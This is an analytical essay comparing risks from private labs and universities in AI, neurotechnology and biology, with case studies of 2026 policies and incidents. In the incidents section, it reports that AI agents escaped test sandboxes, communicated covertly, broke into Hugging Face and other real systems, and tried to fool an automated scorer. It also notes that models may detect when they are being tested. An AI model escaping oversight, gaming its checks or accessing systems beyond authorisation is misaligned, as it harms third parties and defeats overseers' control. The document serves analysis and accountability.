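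Gan also modeled why the share of computing power used for safety could matter. In his main scenario, a lab that uses 5% of all its computing power for safety has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it raises that share to about 15% by diverting computing power from its customers, the chance falls to 58%. If it also does most of the safety work early, the chance falls to about 51%, because early knowledge protects everything the lab does later. Gan took the 75% and much else in the model from a scenario rather than from data, so his results illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate the real danger.

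### Who slowed down in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change comes close to confirming the claim about competition, because a company known for caution had decided that it could not risk stopping alone.

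Anthropic's reasoning had some merit, since pausing might achieve little if a rival would release a similar model a few weeks later with weaker safeguards. But a company in a close race rarely has a significant lead, so the revised policy is least likely to lead to a pause when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

OpenAI provides the best evidence on the other side. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access during training. The company then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall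 Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions slowed OpenAI in its competition with a close rival, and no regulator appears to have ordered them, although several were investigating the company. The training pauses are weaker evidence of caution than they seem, because each followed an incident. Shelving the model is stronger evidence, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public could use the model. But in both cases, OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to continue. By late October, Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to version 6.2.

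Leaders of both companies have also said they support slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development but argued that companies could do so safely by themselves, according to Ghaffary. Ten days after the essay was published, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

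This is not necessarily hypocritical, because an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. But in that case the essay supports the critics' claim about competition, since a company free to be as cautious as it liked would not need its rivals to cooperate.

Anthropic's record on regulation is also mixed. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five goals, one of which is for AI safety to become a universal practice backed by law. Yet an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than no bill.

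### Secrecy and errors

An error that outsiders could have spotted can last longer when only the company is checking. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from its models as very low. Anthropic had overlooked the platforms on which contractors chat with its models to help train them. About 133 million of those chats took place without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had caused real danger, but raised its rating for February from very low to low. Someone outside the company told it about a second problem on the same platforms.

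METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, identified a different weakness in the same report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section on AI doing AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the level of risk.

Both examples support the claim that outsiders catch errors companies miss. They also show that Anthropic is less secretive than Krueger's description suggests, since it published the report, let METR criticise it and then corrected it. Because critics can only correct what a company publishes, the known errors come disproportionately from the more open companies, and nobody can say how many similar errors the others have made.

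Voluntary disclosure grew during the year. In September OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models and released six. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October with internal data and staff interviews, according to Globaia, an organisation that summarises such research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders could not have made this estimate from Anthropic's published papers.

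Secrecy can also keep dangerous technology away from thieves, and companies can afford better protection than most universities. An automatic monitor checks every action by Anthropic's 30,000 research agents before the agent can take it. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Few university groups could build such a system, though few would have that many agents to monitor. But more valuable secrets attract more capable thieves, and Anthropic told investors to expect attacks from foreign governments and from impostors who take jobs at the company. It is unclear whether companies' better security makes up for their being more attractive targets.

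In neurotechnology, the public did not learn for more than two months that most of the threads in Neuralink's first human implant had come loose. But the FDA receives reports that the public does not, and other implant companies have published more than Neuralink, so the claim about secrecy is weaker for implants than for AI. It is stronger for headsets, because customers have almost no way to find out how a company uses their brain recordings.

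Secrecy in biology can raise or lower risk, depending on what a lab withholds. A company with no NIH funding does not have to publish its biosafety committee's minutes, so other labs may never learn from its accidents. But withholding a method for making a virus spread more easily reduces an information hazard, whatever the company's motives.

### Who can stop the work

Krueger's statement that nobody requires independent oversight is slightly too strong. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model once it is on the EU market, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. He is nearly right about the United States, where officials have no routine power to stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

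Companies have a single chain of command. OpenAI's leaders could suspend work with all of its most capable models at once, while a university president would struggle to halt even a dozen research groups that have their own grants and academic freedom. This is an advantage when the person in charge wants to stop, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to object when that person wants to continue.

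Anthropic has tried to build a check on its own leaders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose shares carry no right to profits, elects directors who are to make up most of the board. But a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' share partly addresses the worry about investors, because it protects the founders from shareholders who want the company to move faster, but it also makes the company's caution depend heavily on a few people.

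Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of computing power that goes to safety. This disclosure is valuable, but Anthropic's description of their role does not include a power to stop anything.

The claim is false for implants, since the FDA can block a trial and a review board can suspend one. It is largely true of headsets that companies sell for wellness. In US biology, it is true of much of the work done without federal money, unless it involves an organism on the select agent list.

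| Claim | AI | Neurotechnology | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs develop the most hazardous capability | True of models, less clear for methods | Partly true; universities share the frontier | Mostly false for pathogens |
| Competition and investors reward speed | Mostly true, with some costly exceptions | Partly true; approval rewards safe implants | Weak for pathogens, stronger for DNA suppliers |
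| Secrecy delays the discovery of errors | True, though disclosure is growing | True of headsets and some implant companies | True of accidents; secrecy about methods can help |
| Nobody outside can reliably stop the work | Mostly true in the United States, less so in the EU | False for implants, largely true of headsets | Largely true without federal money |

### What comes from being private

The argument works best for AI, where every claim is at least mostly true. Even there, the claims don't establish the conclusion on their own, because a lab's contribution to risk depends on what would happen if it did not do the work. If a single company in a close race stopped, a rival would probably soon build much the same model, but if all the private labs stopped, no university could currently take their place. Private labs as a group may therefore contribute nearly all the risk from the most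 capable models, even if no single lab could reduce it much by stopping.

Some of the risks that critics blame on private ownership come from working at the frontier. Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also warned that some capabilities may not be discovered until after release. A public laboratory with the same model would face the same problems. Government programmes can also be secretive and race their rivals, as the American and Soviet nuclear weapons programmes did.

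Labs that are private or at the frontier, but not both, are a useful comparison. IBM is private but unusually open, and its AI models are less capable than the leading ones. BrainGate, a university consortium at the frontier of brain implants, took 19 years to publish an overall safety report. Two examples can't settle the matter, but they suggest that private ownership doesn't by itself make a lab secretive, and that academic researchers can also be slow to report on safety.

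The need for revenue does come from being a private company. Few universities have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing that they can pay for only by steadily releasing new models. This is the critics' strongest point about ownership itself, though it is weaker for private nonprofits, which depend on donors instead of customers.

AI lacks outside control more because of how governments wrote the rules than because the labs are private. Private funding makes a large difference in biology, where a lab that takes no federal money escapes many checks that a funded university must accept. But US rules on publicly funded research barely cover the training of AI models, so a university that managed to train a frontier model would not need permission either.

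## The argument that university research poses risks of its own

Universities reward researchers for publishing, but nobody can take back a method once it is published or a model once strangers have downloaded it. Thousands of research groups decide for themselves what to publish, often without knowing which other groups face the same decision. Universities also tend to protect unpublished work less well than large companies do. If these claims are all true, open university research can spread a danger that a closed laboratory would have contained, even when every scientist involved means well.

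The claim about rewards is the easiest to accept. Prizes and jobs tend to go to whoever publishes first, so a scientist who delays a paper for a safety review may lose the credit to a rival. But pressure to publish is dangerous only if true information can do harm and someone is likely to misjudge which information is harmful.

### When true information is dangerous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, and sometimes just from proof that something is possible, because a capable team can then work out the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to one especially potent danger among the many already published.

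A journal can reduce a data hazard by cutting details from a paper, but the title alone may reveal the idea. Suppressing information may also lead an adversary to infer that it is worth having.

Companies guard information for commercial reasons, with non-disclosure agreements, physical security and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. These precautions also keep information from terrorists. They are less reliable when publicity is worth more to the company than secrecy, as it may be to a start-up looking for investors.

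Bostrom writes that the benefits of information often outweigh the harms by so much that the best response to a hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. He does not conclude that scientists should keep more secrets, and he adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests. But he expects scholars to be biased in favour of their own fields, and raises the possibility of giving outsiders a say in what to study. That would be a large change for universities, where the people who judge a paper usually work in its field.

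### One mistaken group can be enough

Suppose 20 university groups have each discovered how to do something dangerous, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group thinks carefully but still has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If the groups err independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the general formula. If *N* groups each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The problem arises even though no group in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic group's decision determines the outcome for everyone.

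The result depends heavily on whether the groups make the same mistakes and whether they consult anyone.

| How the 20 groups decide | Chance of a harmful publication |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, and errors are independent | 64% |
| Each decides alone, but there are four clusters of five groups, and groups in a cluster always make the same mistake | 19% |
| Each decides alone, but all 20 always make the same mistake | 5% |
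| Each needs approval from its own independent reviewer, who also errs 5% of the time | 5% |
| All obey a majority vote, and errors are independent | Less than one in a billion |

Real research groups read the same journals and go to the same conferences, so they probably share some blind spots. Shared errors make it less likely that any group publishes, but they also make consultation less useful. If all 20 groups are always wrong at the same time, a vote will still go wrong 5% of the time, so the one-in-a-billion figure shouldn't be taken literally. A second opinion looks like the most practical remedy, provided a group can't keep asking until it finds a reviewer who agrees.

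The 5% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on how harmful the publication is. If the harm is so obvious that each group has only a 0.1% chance of missing it, the chance that one of the 20 publishes falls to 2%. The curse therefore matters most for results that look almost safe enough to publish.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this may spread the information they are worried about. A group that can't talk to the others can ask what it should believe if it were the only one in favour. Or all the groups can defer to a law, an institution or a vote. But giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem. If any of 20 groups could block a beneficial publication, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 64% of the time.

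Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own proposal, that progress has often come from mavericks who ignored their peers. They answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that scientists are less deferential now than before the Enlightenment, so they need less encouragement to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, takes the objection as a concession that history does not support Bostrom and colleagues. The objection seems much stronger for political dissent than for dangerous pathogens, where one failure could outweigh many successes.

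The formula applies to companies as well as universities. Five companies with the same 5% error rate would have a 23% chance of at least one harmful release. Universities are more exposed to the curse only where more universities than companies can make the discovery.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the Erasmus and Wisconsin teams that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, the papers were ready to publish before government officials were fully aware of the results. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, and in December the board recommended leaving out some of the details (CIDRAP News, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, 2012).

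In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard and tried to limit the data hazard. The idea alone was significant, because scientists had not known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals in this way. But the plan depended on giving the missing details to scientists with a legitimate use for them, and no workable system for doing so existed. In practice, the choice was closer to sharing the details with everyone or with no one. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised full publication, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

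Both teams revised their papers, and the board met again in March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board unanimously favoured publishing the Wisconsin paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the Erasmus paper after further changes. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that they could help health officials monitor the virus, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought the Erasmus paper was "immediately and directly enabling", and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of its findings soon.

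The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April, according to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

The board's members had read the same papers, questioned the scientists and had access to security information, yet a third of them still disagreed with the rest about whether one paper was dangerous. A single research group could therefore plausibly misjudge such a question. However, the scientists and journals did wait for a collective review, which is one of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse. Two teams had also reached similar results at about the same time, so one team's silence would not have kept the idea secret.

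On 29 March, the first day of the board's second meeting, the government issued a policy on dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for both good and harm. The policy was meant to identify such research before anyone had finished a paper on it. From October 2014 to December 2017, the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, then replaced the pause with a special review. These measures applied only to federally funded research.

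### Horsepox and the one willing journal

The University of Alberta's horsepox project was outside those rules. Tonix, the drug company that helped pay for it, hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine and had no US federal research funding at the time. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before it was eradicated. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) argues that the greatest danger came from the published paper, which could make smallpox easier to recreate, rather than from a laboratory accident.

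The university's biosafety officers approved the project. Noyce and Evans, who carried out the experiments, write in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that they also obtained a legal review and that four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. David Evans sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but he did not seek its approval. He said that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of the work.

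Accounts differ on whether Canadian dual-use oversight covered the project. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, writes that the project was not subject to such oversight in either Canada or the United States. ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox* reports that Canadian oversight covered all such research, whoever paid for it, but left the institution to assess the risk. A rule of that kind works only if the institution recognises that the research is risky.

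Two leading journals had rejected the paper by August 2017, according to Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017), though it isn't clear that safety was the reason. Scientists and public-health experts then wrote to the publisher of a third journal, PLOS ONE, to argue against publication. The journal published the paper in January 2018 after review by an internal committee, whose deliberations have stayed private. The unilateralist's curse also applies to journals because, as Inglesby observes, only one has to publish a paper, however many reject it over safety.

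*Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* counters that the experiment demonstrated a capability that experts already assumed to exist, and that no policy can now remove. This is a reasonable response to concerns about spreading the idea, but a weaker defence of publishing the details, since the team could have studied a vaccine without publishing them. The experiment may not have been necessary, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared its own horsepox sample.

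This case is only partly evidence against universities. The laboratory belonged to a university, but a company, Tonix, paid for the work, and its chief executive was one of the paper's three authors. The private funding did not make the work secret, since Tonix was promoting a product to investors and had applied for a patent. Koblentz worried mainly about the sponsor, because exempting privately funded work gives scientists a reason to seek private money for their riskiest projects.

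Under the 2026 policy, a US university that receives federal life-science funding would have to evaluate a similar project, because it would recreate an extinct virus.

### Biological AI models that anyone can download

Universities that build AI tools for biology often release them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including the leading general-purpose language models. Universities built the vast majority of the publicly documented ones, though companies are more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI considers notable. The largest training runs for biology-specific models are about 100 times smaller than those for frontier AI, and progress seems to depend more on data than on computing power. A university group can therefore do frontier work in this area with the resources it has.

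Very few of these tools have safeguards, such as restricted access or training data that leaves out dangerous viruses. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the rest, or fewer than 20 models. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release. Developers had released the weights (learned parameters) for about 23% of the models, the code needed to run them for 58%, and the training data for 46%.

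The 1.4% figure overstates the problem. Many of the models design proteins or drug-like molecules, and many of those probably need no safeguards. Epoch AI also used an AI model to extract most of its data from papers, so it would miss any safeguard that a paper did not mention.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, cites a study with a narrower and more informative count. In that study, 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one leading tool in seven was both. But the study counted easy access as part of misuse potential, which makes the 61.5% figure less surprising. The number of tools also appears to be small, since 61.5% could be 8 out of 13.

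*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer monitor its users, withdraw access or screen its output. It adds that developers often choose openness by default rather than after assessing the risk. This could easily happen in a university, where a doctoral student may post a model alongside a paper because that is standard in the field. Evo 2's developers did remove some viruses from its training data, but anyone with the weights can try to restore the missing knowledge through further training.

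Drug companies already restrict many of their tools and data for commercial reasons. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND said that open tools, including those from universities, were more concerning. She also said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

The risks from universities and companies can combine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that companies' AI agents may reduce the expertise needed to use specialised biological tools, many of which are openly available.

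### How well universities keep secrets

The evidence that universities have weaker security is suggestive but mostly indirect. In the British government's 2025 survey of cyber security breaches, 91% of higher-education institutions reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 74% of large businesses. But the survey included few universities, and its figures include attempts such as fraudulent emails as well as successful thefts. In autumn 2025, hackers got into alumni or fundraising systems at the University of Pennsylvania, Harvard and Princeton. These breaches were serious, but the hackers took personal records rather than dangerous research.

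Universities are plausibly easier to steal from than companies, because they have many visitors, a high turnover of students and separate computer systems in each department. But no public study seems to have compared how well universities and companies protect hazardous research.

Ownership should matter less for the most dangerous pathogens, because select agent inspections cover both universities and companies. The NSABB noted that both bird flu studies had taken place under strict safety conditions and included a government security review.

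Better security would also do nothing about published results, which nobody needs to steal. It protects what a lab holds back, such as unpublished data, a model's weights or the pathogen itself. A university that began to withhold its most dangerous results would therefore need better security than it has now.

### What openness prevents

Published research also helps people defend themselves. Most of the bird flu board thought that knowing which mutations to look for might improve surveillance. In AI, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published an automated way to defeat chatbots' safeguards in 2023, after warning the companies concerned. A company can respond to such a paper by making the models it runs on its own computers safer, but it cannot update the copies of an open model that other people have downloaded, so the paper can leave those copies exposed.

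Scientists can be open about their plans without publishing their methods. If the horsepox team had consulted widely before starting, it might have learned about the existing sample and never recreated the virus. Inglesby wants much more transparency when scientists design, approve and fund a risky experiment, but accepts that it may sometimes be necessary not to publish the work. Academic scientists have career reasons to do almost the opposite. They often keep their plans quiet to avoid being scooped, then publish their methods in full. The biosafety minutes that NIH now requires institutions to post help a little, but they often appear after a committee has approved the work.

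Companies also release models. In Epoch AI's database, 58 of the 253 adapted models build on Meta's protein model ESM-2, the most common starting point, and seven more build on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. Some university releases therefore pass on capability that a company had already made public. These company releases undermine the idea that private labs reliably contain what they discover, but they don't make the university releases any safer.

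### Why the argument is weaker for AI than for biology

Companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released the weights of general-purpose AI models far larger than most academic groups could train. For frontier AI, the unilateralist's curse therefore applies mostly to a handful of companies, any one of which could make a dangerous capability permanently available by releasing a model's weights.

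Academic AI researchers can still add to the risk by publishing methods, such as a cheaper way to train a capable model or remove its safeguards. Closed companies would probably keep more of these methods secret, but they would also use them to build more capable models. Secrecy would therefore limit who has the capability without necessarily slowing its development.

The argument is weak for brain implants, because a criminal could not use a published decoding method without a surgeon and a willing patient. It is somewhat stronger for consumer headsets, since companies could use published methods and shared brain recordings to infer more about their customers.

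The argument that university research poses risks of its own is strongest in biology. Universities do much of the frontier work there, many groups can afford to take part, and a published method or model can remain available while the equipment needed to use it gets cheaper. The 2026 policy's ban leaves out most purely computational work, so for many AI tools, the group that built them decides whether to release them. However, turning a dangerous design into an organism still requires obtaining the DNA and having the skill to use it, which gives DNA suppliers a chance to refuse the order.

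## What the recorded incidents show

Companies have had serious incidents that outsiders learned about late, and academic labs have had incidents despite their review boards and public funders. The record is therefore consistent with criticisms of both private labs and universities. The details of each case (what happened, who was exposed, who found out and how soon, and what followed) are more informative than the number of cases on each side.

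### AI agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had left out some of the safeguards it builds into public products to see what the models could do without them. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped it. Over about two and a half days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

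Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruding AI agents' access included a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests. The harm was small compared with the access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents gained close to administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers, so the damage depended largely on which goals they happened to pursue.

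Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI's security system raised an alert on 19 July. By 20 July the company had worked out that the agents were its own, and it announced this on 21 July.

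OpenAI could have known much sooner. In late May, nearly eight weeks earlier, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal system, which OpenAI repaired before restarting the tests. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that outage did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. Secrecy towards outsiders doesn't explain this part of the delay, because the people in charge at OpenAI didn't understand the problem either.

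OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at the company for six days. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to work in isolation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They didn't need to, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were guarding against.

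Hugging Face's investigators had thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test. That was a reasonable conclusion from what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers, but METR could also read the agents' reasoning. This is a good argument for giving outside investigators access to a company's own records after an incident.

The METR investigation was not fully independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered, which left out the warnings in May, and could remove any non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. There were far too many records for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI tools that it called "often-unreliable". It also admits that it edited some of the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing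 important to them, except where the text notes it. Its account is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but METR did not examine whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

After the attack, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly, put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning, and paused some training. Fifteen states demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California is suing for remedies that include up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it can prove. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times reported. If a court agreed, that would support the critics' claim about incentives. When another agent got out in September, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but California alleges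 that the training run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers stepped in.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful program that ran on 15 real systems.

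Anthropic found all three cases the day after it started looking and notified the organisations three days later. By then, though, roughly three months had passed since the first break-in, and neither of the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and began discussing an outside review with METR. It described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That fairly describes much of what happened, but one of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real. The newest model stopped once it realised this, though Anthropic rightly cautions that three cases can't establish a trend.

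In Australia, OpenAI knew about a breach caused by one of its agents for more than four weeks before the government did. On 19 June the agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on government emails. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email the government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

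The agent had obtained aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. The breach has also strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government may introduce in 2027.

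Of the three AI cases, this one best supports the claim that company secrecy delays the discovery of errors. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs and may have wanted to check the finding, but it could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

### Neuralink's animals and an unlicensed laboratory

Neuralink's early monkey experiments took place at the University of California, Davis, between 2017 and 2020. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns against animal experiments, sued the university for the records and complained to the US Department of Agriculture in February 2022. Neuralink denied mistreating the monkeys but acknowledged that vets had put down six of them for medical reasons, including suspected infections linked to the implant.

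Later allegations came from inside the company. In its December 2022 report on employees' complaints about haste, Reuters said the company had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, including more than 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. In one study, staff had put wrong-sized implants into 25 of 60 pigs. The total alone isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because researchers routinely kill animals at the end of an implant study to examine the tissue.

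The Department of Agriculture found no new breaches at Neuralink, and the Department of Transportation fined the company $2,480 over its handling of hazardous materials. FDA inspectors found gaps in the records of animal experiments at Neuralink's California site in June 2023, weeks after the agency had allowed a human trial. Reuters reported an investigation by the Department of Agriculture's inspector general, but no charges appear to have followed.

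These outcomes clear Neuralink of most of the legal accusations, but they don't show that its experiments were careful. US animal-welfare law leaves most decisions about an experiment to a committee that the institution appoints, and a mistake that wastes an animal's life may break no rule. The case also shows how ownership affects disclosure. Campaigners could get the early records because a public university held them. They had no similar right after Neuralink moved its animals to its own site in 2020, and the later problems became public because employees talked about them.

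Officials did not know about a laboratory in Reedley, a small city in California, until December 2022, when Jesalyn Harper, a city code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside, a company called Prestige Biotech was running an unlicensed laboratory connected with the sale of pregnancy and Covid-19 tests. Officials found about 1,000 mice and thousands of containers of biological material, some with labels naming HIV, tuberculosis and other serious diseases.

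The workers faced the most obvious danger, though officials did not link any outbreak to the building. The city and county destroyed the material in 2023. A congressional committee criticised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for declining to test the samples first. Without those tests, nobody can be sure what all the containers held. In October 2023 federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, who they said ran the business, with distributing misbranded medical tests and lying to the FDA. The charges did not address the danger from the pathogens.

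The Reedley case is strong evidence that a private lab can go unnoticed if it takes no public money and tells no one what it is doing. A university lab would be harder to hide from colleagues, the university and its biosafety committee. But the case is weak evidence about frontier companies, since Prestige Biotech seems to have sold ordinary test kits and there is no good evidence that it did advanced research.

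### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI could be, and did not tell users they were arguing with a machine. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, an AI model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, to tailor the argument to them.

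The forum's moderators didn't detect the experiment. The researchers told them about it afterwards, and the moderators told users in late April 2025. Users had no chance to refuse, and some had discussed painful subjects with an invented victim. Nobody reported physical harm, and the experiment probably reached far fewer people than Facebook's 2012 study of emotions.

A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plans in April 2024. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding under the university's procedures. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The study therefore had ethics review but no binding oversight, which a US institutional review board could have provided.

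The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially said that suppressing the paper would be out of proportion to the harm, but the researchers decided not to publish after public criticism and a legal threat from Reddit. The university also promised stricter review and said that researchers would consult online communities before such experiments. The main consequence, the decision not to publish, followed public anger that the ethics committee had had a chance to prevent a year earlier.

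### Infections and escapes

The incident record in biology is much longer. In a 2024 article in The Lancet Microbe, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues reviewed published reports of laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes. Their main results group the infections by pathogen, not by whether a government, university or company owned the lab, so the totals don't show which sector is safer.

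Half of the infections (154) came from *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. US health officials have traced several outbreaks to teaching and clinical laboratories, where a student might carry the bacterium home on a pen or notebook. One person in the review died of such an infection, but these cases are little help in judging the risks of frontier research.

In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while working with a pathogen on the select agent list. The university was legally required to report the infection promptly but did not. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, uncovered it more than a year later through a public-records request. The CDC then suspended the university's select agent research, and the university paid $1 million to settle the matter.

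Some of the worst incidents have happened at government and state-owned facilities. In 2004, researchers at a government virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, and one researcher's mother died of it. In 2019, a state-owned vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria escaped in its exhaust. More than 10,000 people later tested positive. The outbreak was discovered several months after the leak began, when students and staff at a neighbouring veterinary institute became infected.

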